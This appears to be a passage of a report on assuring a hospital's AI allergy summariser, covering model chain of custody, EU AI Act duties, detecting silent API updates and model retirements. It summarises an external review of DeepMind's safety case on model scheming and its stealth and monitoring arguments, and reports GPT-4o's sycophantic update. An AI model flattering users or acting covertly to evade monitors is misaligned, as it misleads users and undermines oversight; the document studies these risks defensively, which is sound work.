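A chain of custody is a checkable link from the model that was evaluated to the model that is being served. Abraham and Bucknall looked for this link in the latest safety reports from nine developers. For a chain to be complete, the report had to name a unique version, customers had to be able to call that version, and the methods had to be clear enough for an outsider to repeat the evaluation. They found no complete chain.

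Even when a report names the right snapshot, the identifier in each reply is only the developer's label. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check that the weights, standing instructions and filters behind that label match those in the evaluation.

Some hosts provide parts of the link. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs individual models, and precision can affect a model's behaviour. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that companies lack these links by choice, not for technical reasons. Their conclusion is convincing for numerical precision, which hosts already know and only have to publish, but less convincing for hashes of closed models, which outsiders cannot compute for themselves.

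Abraham and Bucknall measured public disclosure and make no claim about how carefully the companies work in private. A large customer may learn more under contract. Meta restricted access to its API during part of the study, so its low score may partly reflect information the scorer could not verify.

They also propose rules that would require a developer to run a new evaluation after a large change in capabilities or refusals, update its documentation when the answers to a fixed set of prompts drift, and issue a notice when it changes a component such as a filter. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrative. The notices would help the hospital most, because it would then know when to repeat its own tests.

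### Contracts that restrict testing

If the developer's evidence falls short, the hospital can rely more on its own tests, provided the contract allows them. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that may restrict benchmarking, the systematic measurement of a model's performance. Cohere bans it explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI place restrictions on using their services to build competing products, and the wording could plausibly cover benchmarking.

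The count of six therefore depends on a broad reading of five contracts. A hospital that counts missing allergies is not building a rival model, so a developer would have little reason to object. Researchers who publish comparisons between models may have more to worry about. Abraham and Bucknall cite press reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models in July 2025 under a clause of this kind, with benchmarking among the stated concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the episode is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a hospital.

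An explicit ban on benchmarking is a more serious problem. Cohere earned the highest percentage on the scorecard, 62.9%, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. Yet its terms forbid using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The hospital should get written permission before running thousands of letters through such a model to measure its failure rate. It should also check the host's terms, since Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

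The permission should cover sharing the results as well as running the tests. The hospital may need to show the results to a regulator or an outside reviewer, and other hospitals could learn from the failures it finds. If the contract forbids sharing, the hospital may have good evidence that it cannot use in its safety case.

Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbour to protect people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. They suggest it might require non-commercial intent. This condition could exclude a private hospital group, or a consultancy that tests models for hospitals, so lawmakers would have to word it carefully.

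### What reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not obtain

A developer could instead publish a complete safety case. Google DeepMind did so for one risk from Gemini 2.5 Pro, scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviews that safety case. DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the necessary abilities.

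Six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft of their paper. Apart from that, they relied on published material, in which they could not find:

- whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research
- how much harm counted as "severe"
- whether "the model" included tools, memory and guardrails
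- which staff would use the model, for what tasks and under what supervision
- the hazard analysis and risk targets behind the argument
- how long the safety case was supposed to remain valid.

These gaps limited what the reviewers could conclude. They had to choose their own definition of severe harm, which included losses above $1 billion. They also did not know whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to one research team or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

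The reviewers also questioned DeepMind's argument. DeepMind assumes that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm, and infers that a model under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth to cause it. As a counterexample, they cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes, without anyone needing to hide anything. The reviewers judged the test results moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use.

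The reviewers wanted to know when the safety case would expire, partly because it relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which DeepMind was likely to improve. They asked developers to state and justify how long a safety case is valid, to monitor for signs that the argument no longer holds, and to name the events that require a new evaluation, such as model updates, jumps in capability and changes in how people use the model. They warned that results for one version do not carry over to the next unless the developer controls the changes and repeats the relevant tests.

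Some of their criticisms concern form, because they applied Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 and marked the safety case down where it departed from that method's rules. Their questions about the system, its users and its period of validity do not depend on the method. They also praised DeepMind for publishing and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

The hospital would have similar questions about any safety case it received from a developer, and fewer resources to pursue them. This review took about four person-months, and few deployers could repeat that work for every new model. A developer who wants customers to rely on its safety case would therefore have to make the conditions of use clear from the start.

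### What EU law obliges developers to provide

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build on them. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, describes two sets of documents. Authorities can request the first, which is technical documentation that includes the results of the developer's evaluations. The second is for "providers of AI systems" that intend to integrate the model. A hospital that built its own summariser in the EU would probably count as such a provider, but one that bought a finished summariser might not.

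The information for these providers must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents:

- the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and licence
- its release date and methods of distribution
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
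- the technical means needed to integrate it, and how it interacts with other software and hardware
- information about the data used for training, testing and validation, where applicable.

The list would help the hospital connect the model to its software. It might also help the hospital judge whether the model was trained on similar letters, if the developer described the training data in enough detail. But the list does not include evaluation results, failure rates or notice of changes. The hospital could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without knowing how often it fails. The developer could reply that the duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Act's wording allows both arguments.

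Developers who sign the transparency chapter of the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) agree to keep their documentation up to date, including for new versions of a model. They also agree to keep earlier documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, which could help someone investigating an old incident. They commit to answering downstream companies' requests for further information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, but only if the company needs the information to understand the model for its own system and to comply with the EU AI Act. Trade secrets remain protected.

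The 14-day commitment gives the hospital a reason to ask precise questions, such as which snapshot the developer evaluated, which filters the API applies, and whether the developer has results for medical summaries. An answer to any of these would be more useful than most of the Annex XII list.

The code's standard form has an entry for evidence of the model's authenticity, which could supply part of the missing chain of custody. But the entry is meant for authorities, not downstream companies. For a model that runs as a service, the form's example of such evidence is the web address where customers send requests. The address identifies the service but cannot show which model is running behind it, so even an authority might not be able to complete the chain from this entry.

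The code also has a chapter on safety and security, but it applies only to the most advanced models and covers systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to the public. A developer could follow the chapter fully without measuring how often its model omits an allergy.

### Confidential evidence and outside evaluators

Developers have some good reasons to withhold details. Barrett and colleagues accept that a developer may need to restrict information about its internal infrastructure, monitoring systems, security settings and evaluation materials. Someone who knew exactly how a monitor worked could evade it more easily. Other reasons serve the developer more than the public. Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist stricter disclosure rules because these would raise costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their freedom to change a service.

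A specific guarantee would also increase the developer's responsibility. A company that sells one model for thousands of uses cannot test them all, so it may not want to promise an omission rate for letters it has never seen. But it has much less excuse for refusing to say which model snapshot produced a published test result.

**Private disclosure.** The developer could show its evidence to the hospital under a confidentiality agreement. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers who withhold evidence at least disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it. The agreement would have to cover the hospital's reviewer and regulator, because otherwise the people who approve the safety case could not check one of its steps. A single hospital group may lack the bargaining power to get such an agreement, although several hospitals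 could negotiate together.

An independent auditor could examine the evidence and publish only a conclusion. Barrett and colleagues cite reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as the work closest to their own. An auditor with access to the servers could also check M4 directly by comparing a hash of the model in service with a hash of the model the developer evaluated. The hospital could then cite a signed statement with a date and a version. The statement would cover the filters and settings only if the auditor had checked those too, and it would be out of date after the next change. To give a longer-lasting guarantee, the auditor would also have to examine how the developer approves and records changes.

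Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer's organisation, could see changes as they happen, which yearly auditors cannot. But they would depend on the developer for access and might become less critical of colleagues they saw every day. They would also probably concentrate on the most serious risks, and their contracts might stop them from telling customers what they found. The hospital would benefit most if the evaluators could issue a dated notice whenever something changed behind a snapshot, even one without technical details.

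An outside evaluator could also support M1 if hospitals supplied a shared set of anonymised letters with known allergies. The evaluator could keep the letters secret so that the developer could not tune the model to them. It could then run the test on every new snapshot. Each hospital would still have to show that its own letters were similar to the shared set, and M2 would still depend on the hospital's own patient records.

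Until such arrangements exist, the hospital can try to negotiate a contract that specifies the exact model snapshot, requires the developer to give notice before changing anything that affects the model's behaviour, and allows the hospital to test the model and share the results. If the developer refuses to give notice, the hospital will have to look for changes itself by comparing the model's answers over time.

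## Updates behind an unchanged model name and how to detect them

Assumption M4 in the hospital's safety case is that the model answering its calls is the snapshot the hospital tested. The hospital cannot confirm this from the identifier in each reply, because the identifier may stay the same when the service changes. A change may affect the model, the components the host puts around it, or the software and hardware that run it.

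### What can change behind a name

The developer can train the model further or point an alias at a new snapshot. The host can also store the same weights at lower numerical precision, which slightly changes the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word).

The host can change the parts of the system around the model: its standing instructions, filters, tools and the routing that decides which server receives a request. The version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with altered standing instructions three times in 2025. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third. The same GPT-5 snapshot can also behave differently on Microsoft's Azure than on OpenAI's own API because, according to Abraham and Bucknall,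 Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's API does not.

Finally, engineers regularly update the serving software, which includes the compiler that translates the model's calculations for a particular chip and the code that selects each token. They may also move the model to different chips.

These changes take away the evidence for the hospital's safety case, because the hospital tested the service as it was before the change, but few would immediately make a claim in the case false. Two claims stay true after every change in the table because they don't depend on what the model returns: no summary can alter a patient's record, and staff write the summaries for patients whose allergy field is empty. The table uses the hospital's numbered assumptions about how often the model omits allergies (M1), whether the omissions cluster on allergies missing from the patient record (M2),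 whether the allergy line ever names a drug to say the patient isn't allergic to it (M3), and which snapshot is answering (M4).

| Change | Claims that lose their evidence | What else survives | Does calling a fixed snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights behind an alias | M1 to M4 | Nothing | Yes, if the developer keeps its promise |
| Same weights at lower precision | M1 to M3, and M4 in substance, although the identifier still matches | Nothing for certain | Only if the promise covers precision and the host keeps it |
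| Host's standing instructions or tools | M1 to M3, especially M3 if the format of the allergy line changes | M4, for the weights | No |
| Host's filters | M1 to M3, if a filter blocks or cuts some summaries | M4, for the weights | No |
| Routing to the wrong server | M1 to M4, for the letters sent there | M1 to M4, for all other letters | No |
| Serving software or chips | M1 to M3, perhaps for only a few requests | M4, for the weights | No |

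The claim that the automatic check flags 95% of omissions depends on M2 and M3, so it loses its support whenever they do.

Calling a fixed snapshot reliably prevents only the change in the first row, though that is often the largest. Even a name with a version number may not keep pointing to the same model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 January 2026 the host Together AI redirected calls for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. Together AI recorded the switch in its public change log, but a customer who did not read the log would have seen calls to the old name keep working.

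### Ten releases under one alias

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall used DeepSeek's release notes to count ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months. One of them, DeepSeek-V2.5, merged DeepSeek's general and coding models. DeepSeek kept the names "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-coder" so that customers' software would keep working, and for a time both led to the same model.

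DeepSeek announced these updates, so a hospital that followed the release notes would have known when its evidence expired. But collecting the 2,995 letters for its main test takes about 11 days, and an alias moves to the new model on the day of the release. Clinicians would therefore have been reading summaries from each new model before the hospital had finished testing it.

### An update that passed its developer's tests

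In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days. The model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI reported that the update had done well in its standard evaluations and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

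The name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout, and users of a chatbot cannot choose a snapshot. The case also shows that the developer may not know that an update has made something worse. A sycophantic summariser might leave out a penicillin allergy because the referring doctor wrote that he doubted it. If neither the developer nor the hospital had tested such letters, the omission would first appear in a real patient's summary.

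### Faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models' responses worse in August and September 2025, although the models themselves had not changed. Calling a fixed snapshot did not protect customers from these faults.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request was misrouted was likely to have the next one misrouted too. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

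The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on some servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who wrote in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. The third arose when Anthropic improved its code for selecting tokens and removed an old workaround, which exposed a compiler fault that sometimes discarded the most probable token. This fault depended on factors such as how many requests the server was processing together, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

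Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, it told users in its status notice *Model output quality* (2025) that it had identified the causes. Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and three overlapping faults produced contradictory complaints. It has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

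The same faults would have had a modest effect on the hospital, even if the wrong servers had dropped every allergy, which is far worse than anything Anthropic reported. The hospital sends the model 280 letters that mention an allergy each week. If 0.8% of them were affected, the omissions that reach clinicians would rise from 2.0 to 2.1 a week. If the share stayed at 16% for a whole week, they would rise to 4.0, twice the target. The automatic check would catch most of the extra omissions if it still flagged 95% of them.

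### Comparing new outputs with a stored set

In an early study from 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured such changes by running several benchmarks on successive versions of ChatGPT. Chauvin and colleagues point out that this takes thousands of queries. They add that the versions were presented as different, so the results could not show whether a single version stays constant. A later project, DailyBench, ran benchmarks on five models four times a day, but it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Researchers have since developed methods that compare outputs directly instead of scoring them.

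Most of these methods are two-sample tests. When the hospital finishes its safety tests, it sends a fixed set of prompts, several times each, and stores the outputs. Later it sends the same prompts with the same settings and calculates how likely a difference this large between the two sets of outputs would be if nothing had changed. It repeats each prompt because the wording varies between calls. Setting the temperature (the randomness in choosing tokens) to zero does not solve this. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared local copies of two open models with API services at temperature zero on 100 prompts, and the outputs never matched exactly.

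Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. They define the similarity of two outputs to the same prompt as the number of positions at which both have the same token. Apart from some rescaling, the statistic is

D = (average similarity among old outputs) + (average similarity among new outputs) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new outputs)

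If the model has not changed, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. Suppose two old outputs agree on 20 of 50 tokens on average, and so do two new ones, but an old output and a new one agree on only 15. D is then 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. To check whether chance would produce a D this large, the tester mixes the old and new outputs, splits them at random into two groups and calculates D again, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a D as large as the real one, the tester reports a change. This test has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

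In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues had five open models continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages for 50 tokens. They compared each original model with altered versions, some at lower precision and some with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With an average of ten outputs per prompt, or 250 in total, the median detection rate was 77.4%. The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

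It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. This suggests that full fine-tuning is hard to confine to one subject. When Gao and colleagues swapped one model for another, they detected about three in four swaps between members of the Llama family and all other swaps.

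They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, counting each host's service for each model as one endpoint. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Some differences were as large as if the host had substituted another company's model. An audit of one endpoint cost less than $1. One of the three researchers, Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that he did the work in his role at Stanford.

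The researchers in these audits could run Meta's weights themselves and use the outputs as a reference, which the hospital can't do with a closed model. The rank-based test that *DiFR* (2025) describes also needs a local copy of the model, to generate about 100 completions for every prompt. The hospital can only compare the closed model's current outputs with outputs it stored earlier. It can find out whether the service has changed since then, but not whether it was getting the right snapshot when it stored them.

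### How well the test works against a host that hides a change

Cai and colleagues studied hosts that secretly replace a model with a cheaper one. Classifiers that read the outputs were about 50% accurate at telling a model from its lower-precision version, which is no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer.

Benchmark scores were little better. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the larger Llama 3 model scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% at eight bits. Cai and colleagues also tried Gao and colleagues' method on smaller models at eight-bit precision, and it detected the change less than 20% of the time. This is consistent with the median of 77.4%, which also covers changes that are easier to detect, but it is a reason not to rely on that figure for every model.

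A host can make detection even harder by replacing only some of the answers. When 20% of the outputs came from the substitute, the test did no better than chance. Anthropic's routing fault sent 16% of requests to the wrong servers in its worst hour. Those servers may have changed the outputs more than Cai and colleagues' substitute did, but a test of this kind could easily have missed the fault.

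A dishonest host could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the right model. The hospital has little reason to suspect this, but it can guard against it with little effort by using invented referral letters as test prompts and sending them through its normal account at varying times of day. Varying the times would also help detect accidental faults that appear only at busy hours.

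### Tests that need only one token

Chauvin and colleagues use log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. Some APIs return these for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The tester sends the single letter "x" several times, asking for one token of output each time, then averages each token's log probability and compares the averages with the stored ones. Random splits again show whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Log probabilities fluctuate a little even when the model is unchanged, because a server processes each request together with other customers' requests, which affects the rounding.

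B3IT, a later method from some of the same authors, works without log probabilities. It looks for "border inputs", short prompts after which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero the model should always choose the likelier token, but when the two are this close, tiny numerical fluctuations decide between them, so both appear across repeated queries. Even a small change to the model usually widens the gap enough that only one appears.

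To find border inputs, the tester sends many random short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different first tokens. The tester then samples each of these 50 times for the reference set. If the two tokens are equally likely, later outputs can all be the same by chance even if the model has not changed. The probability is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, with three later outputs and about 0.2% with ten. Chauvin and colleagues therefore pooled five border inputs and, when they monitored real services, counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

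The table compares the cost of a year of hourly tests at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The score is the probability that the method rates an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | What the tester sends | Yearly cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts, with 50 tokens of output | $146 | 0.67 |
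| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x", with one token of output | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| B3IT | 5 border inputs, 3 times each, with one token of output | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The first three scores come from one experiment on five small open models, and the fourth from a later experiment on nine. The same researchers designed the benchmark and the two cheapest methods. They deliberately included very small changes, such as a single step of fine-tuning, which partly explains why Model Equality Testing scored low. It is much better at detecting a switch to a different model.

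Low cost matters most to researchers who monitor hundreds of services. A hospital with one model could afford any of these methods, so it should choose by what its API allows. Only 23% of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned log probabilities. Cai and colleagues reported in a March 2025 survey that OpenAI supplied log probabilities but Anthropic did not. B3IT found border inputs on 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints. On two of the others, it failed because the host hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. Closed models that reason before they answer may often have the same problem.

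### Changes found in commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues tracked the log probabilities of 189 endpoints every hour, some for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year, and all but three affected open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which they observed for a combined 6.9 years. If changes are equally likely on every endpoint, this supports a claim of fewer than about 0.43 detectable changes per endpoint per year, with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for a run of tests without a failure.

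Most of these changes are unconfirmed. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may also have missed small changes.

Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT and found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. At that rate, each endpoint would change about 2.4 times a year, nearly three times the earlier rate, but the sample was small and the methods differed. The switch at Together AI was one of the eight, and the company's change log confirms the date.

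### How many alarms to accept

A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 3.7 false alarms a year (365 × 0.01). The chance of at least one in a year is 97%. An hourly test at the same rate would produce about 88 a year.

Real changes may be rarer than that. If the hospital's endpoint changed 0.86 times a year, the average found by log-probability tracking, and the test raised one alarm for each change, only about 1 alarm in 5 would be genuine. Staff who had investigated several false alarms might not take a real one seriously.

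The hospital could lower the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, or about one false alarm every three years, but the test would then miss more real changes. Repeating the test with fresh outputs as soon as an alarm occurs would usually work better. If the two tests are independent, both give a false alarm only once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. Requiring a second alarm also misses more real changes, because a test that detects a certain change 77% of the time would detect it twice in a row only 60% of the time.

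If a change lasts, the hospital can test for it again the next day. A daily test that detects the change only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of catching it at least once in ten days. There are fewer chances to catch a short fault, such as the stray characters in Anthropic's Opus models. They appeared only between 25 and 28 August, so a daily test would have had at most four chances to detect them.

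These calculations assume that the tests are independent, but all of them use the same stored outputs. If those outputs happened to be unusual, false alarms would come in runs, and repeating the test would seem to confirm them. A larger stored set reduces this risk, and the hospital has to collect it only once.

### Harmless changes that set off an alarm

These tests detect any difference in the outputs, including an improvement. If a new version wrote "the patient" instead of "this patient", a sensitive test would detect a change even though every allergy was still listed. In one of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts tokens into text.

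Larger differences in outputs are only loosely associated with larger changes in performance. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of a model on programming tasks, the size of the difference in outputs accounted for about 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. Lower precision also does not always reduce accuracy. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the smaller Llama 3 model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 20.4% to 15.2% at eight-bit precision, while the larger model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions rose from 29.6% to 33.2%.

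An alarm therefore means that the hospital's evidence may no longer apply, and only a test with letters can show whether the model now omits more allergies. The hospital can run a small version of that test every day, using 100 invented letters that each mention an allergy. Suppose that the model omits the allergy in 10% of cases on average, the most that M1 allows, and that the results are independent. If the hospital sets the alarm to go off at 18 or more omissions, it will get a false alarm on 1% of days. The test would detect a rise in the omission rate to 20% on about 73% of days, but a rise to 12% on only about 5%.

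The hospital's routine work can also reveal a change in the model. Staff correct about 27 omissions in an ordinary week, and a sudden rise to 50 would be hard to explain by chance. This count includes only the omissions that the automatic check flags, so it would not reveal a change that made the model leave out allergies that are not in the patient record.

### Dangerous changes that set off none

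A dangerous change can also leave the answers to the test prompts unaffected. Suppose the host adds a filter against advice on drug misuse, and it removes the medication history from 1 letter in 1,000. The model's answer to "x" would not change. A fixed set of 100 letters drawn at random has a 90% chance of containing no letter that triggers the filter. If it contains none, the hospital could repeat the test every day for years without finding the fault. Testing fresh letters each day would give the hospital a new chance to find it, although the results would vary more because the letters differ. The hospital could use both a fixed set to detect general changes and a fresh sample of real letters to look for changes that affect few letters.

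Tests of the first token would also miss changes to when the model stops. Chauvin and colleagues note that a host could make such changes to shorten answers at busy times, though they consider this rare. For the hospital, however, a shorter summary is a more serious problem than an altered first word, because it may leave out the allergy. Recording the length of every summary would be a simple way to detect this shortening.

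Monitoring cannot catch every update. A change that affects 1 letter in 100,000 could go unnoticed for a year at the hospital's volume, so the hospital still needs guards that work whatever the model returns.

### Proof that the model is the same

The hospital would need less monitoring if the host could prove which model it was running. Three methods could provide some proof, but all need the host's cooperation.

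| Method | What the host has to do | What the hospital still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | Compute a short code from the files it serves and publish it for each version | That the servers really run those files |
| Attested hardware | Run the model in a protected area of suitable chips and supply signed records of what it loaded | The chip's manufacturer, and everything outside the protected area |
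| Cryptographic proof | Commit to a fixed set of weights and compute a proof for each answer | That the committed weights are the ones the developer evaluated |

A content hash, such as Replicate's, is the easiest of these to provide, but the hospital has to trust the host to report it correctly. A hash would therefore reveal an update that the host records honestly, but not a request that the host sends to the wrong server by mistake.

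Attested hardware deals with part of this problem. The chip has an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that the host's other software cannot alter. The chip measures the code and weights loaded there and signs the result, which the customer compares with a published value. Cai and colleagues consider this the most robust defence against a host that substitutes models. They ran an open model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia chip with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to begin its answer.

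That overhead is modest, but it may not be the same for the largest closed models. Anthropic, for example, splits each of its models across tens of chips or more and uses three makes of hardware. The host would also have to run an attestation service. Cai and colleagues add that customers could understand what the chip had measured only if the serving software were open source and somebody distributed or verified the correct hash of the weights. A developer could publish that hash without revealing the weights, but it might be less willing to publish its serving software. As a compromise, an independent auditor could examine the software in confidence.

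Cryptographic proofs require the least trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets the host show that an answer came from a particular set of weights without disclosing them. Chauvin and colleagues report that zkLLM, one such system, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is too slow for a busy service. The hospital could wait that long for a routine referral, but the host would have to pay for the extra computing and would probably pass on the cost. TOPLOC, which uses a special kind of hash, is faster but gives less mathematical certainty.

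All three methods prove only what they cover. The host can change its filters and standing instructions without affecting the attestation if they run outside the protected area. If the attestation covers the whole service, the signed value will change with every routine software patch, perhaps several times a week. The hospital would then know about each change immediately, but would still have to send the model letters to find out whether it omitted more allergies than before.

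## Retirements and sudden withdrawals

After a silent update, the hospital's calls still work, although the system answering them has changed. A retirement is the planned shutdown of a model, after which calls to it fail. The developer announces the date beforehand, so the hospital knows when its evidence will stop applying. In a sudden withdrawal, the hospital loses access with little or no notice.

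### What a retirement does to the safety case

The hospital's test results apply to only one snapshot of the model. When the hospital moves to a successor, it needs new evidence on how often the model omits an allergy (M1), whether omissions cluster on allergies missing from the patient record (M2) and whether the model ever denies an allergy in the allergy line (M3). Even a successor that does better on most tasks may omit allergies more often in letters that use one clinic's template.

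The hospital can reuse the automatic check's code but not its 95% figure, because it measured that figure on the old model's omissions, and the new model's omissions may be harder to catch.

The hospital may also be unable to call the new model with the same settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject requests that change the temperature from its default. A hospital that had tested and run an older model at temperature zero could not use that setting with these models.

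Retirement also makes any claim that the service is available false from a known date. If the safety case says that clinicians get a summary of every urgent letter on the day it arrives, that stops being true unless something else produces the summaries.

The claims that don't depend on the model still hold, and so does the reasoning behind the 1 in 1,000 target. The hospital can also reuse its test letters with known allergies.

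### How much notice companies give

OpenAI sets its minimum retirement notice by type of model, and Anthropic has one minimum for all publicly released models. Google's *Gemini deprecations* promises advance notice but doesn't specify how much. Google Cloud, which sells the same models through its own platform, announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out.

Cloud hosts have their own retirement rules. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models through its Bedrock service. *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers models that launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026, and *Model lifecycle* covers later ones. Microsoft also publishes minimum periods, as does the data company Databricks in its *Generative AI models maintenance policy*.

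| Company | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | 60 days |
| Google and Google Cloud | No stated minimum |
| AWS, older models | 6 months |
| AWS, newer models | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model |
| Microsoft | 60 days for generally available models (as of July 2025), 30 days before it upgrades a preview |
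| Databricks | 3 months for customers who pay per token, 6 months for those who reserve capacity |

OpenAI may shorten its six-month notice period if safety or compliance requires it. Anthropic now stays close to its minimum notice period. It has given 60 to 62 days' notice of every retirement announced since December 2025, compared with about six months for Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus.

Some companies also publish the earliest date on which they might retire a model. For example, Anthropic will not retire Claude Opus 5.5 before 22 September 2027, a year after its release. Google listed 16 October 2026 as the earliest date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These dates are more useful for planning than the notice periods, because the hospital knows them when it chooses a model.

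Preview models are a poor basis for a safety case. Google released a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 3 March 2026 and set its shutdown for 25 May, 83 days later. Yet in June 2026, Google recommended a preview as the replacement for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stable model. A hospital that followed this advice would no longer have known the minimum time its model would remain available.

### One model, several retirement dates

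Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own platforms on 20 April 2026. AWS kept it running in most regions until 10 September, 143 days longer. In six other regions, AWS listed end dates of 13 or 27 November. The gap is similar for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a retirement date of 30 November 2026 at Anthropic and 8 April 2027 at AWS.

A host can also retire a model before its developer does. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o and recommended GPT-5.5 as the replacement. Microsoft listed 1 October for the same snapshot, 22 days earlier, and suggested GPT-5.1. A deployer using the snapshot through Microsoft that read only OpenAI's page would have had the wrong date and tested the wrong successor.

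The host's general policy may not match its own list of dates either. AWS says older models spend at least six months in a "Legacy" state before it retires them, but its table gives Claude 3 Haiku a Legacy period of only 31 to 43 days in the six late regions. The hospital therefore has to look up the date for its model in its region.

A hospital can switch to AWS for a later retirement date only if it is already a customer there, because AWS doesn't let new customers use a model in the Legacy state. AWS moved Claude Sonnet 4 into that state on the day Anthropic announced the model's retirement, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight days after the announcement. The hospital also has to keep using the model on AWS, because existing customers may lose access to a Legacy model after 15 days of inactivity.

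AWS also warns of higher prices, set by the model's provider, in the later part of the Legacy period. The hospital would still need to run some tests, because another host may use different filters and serving software with the same weights.

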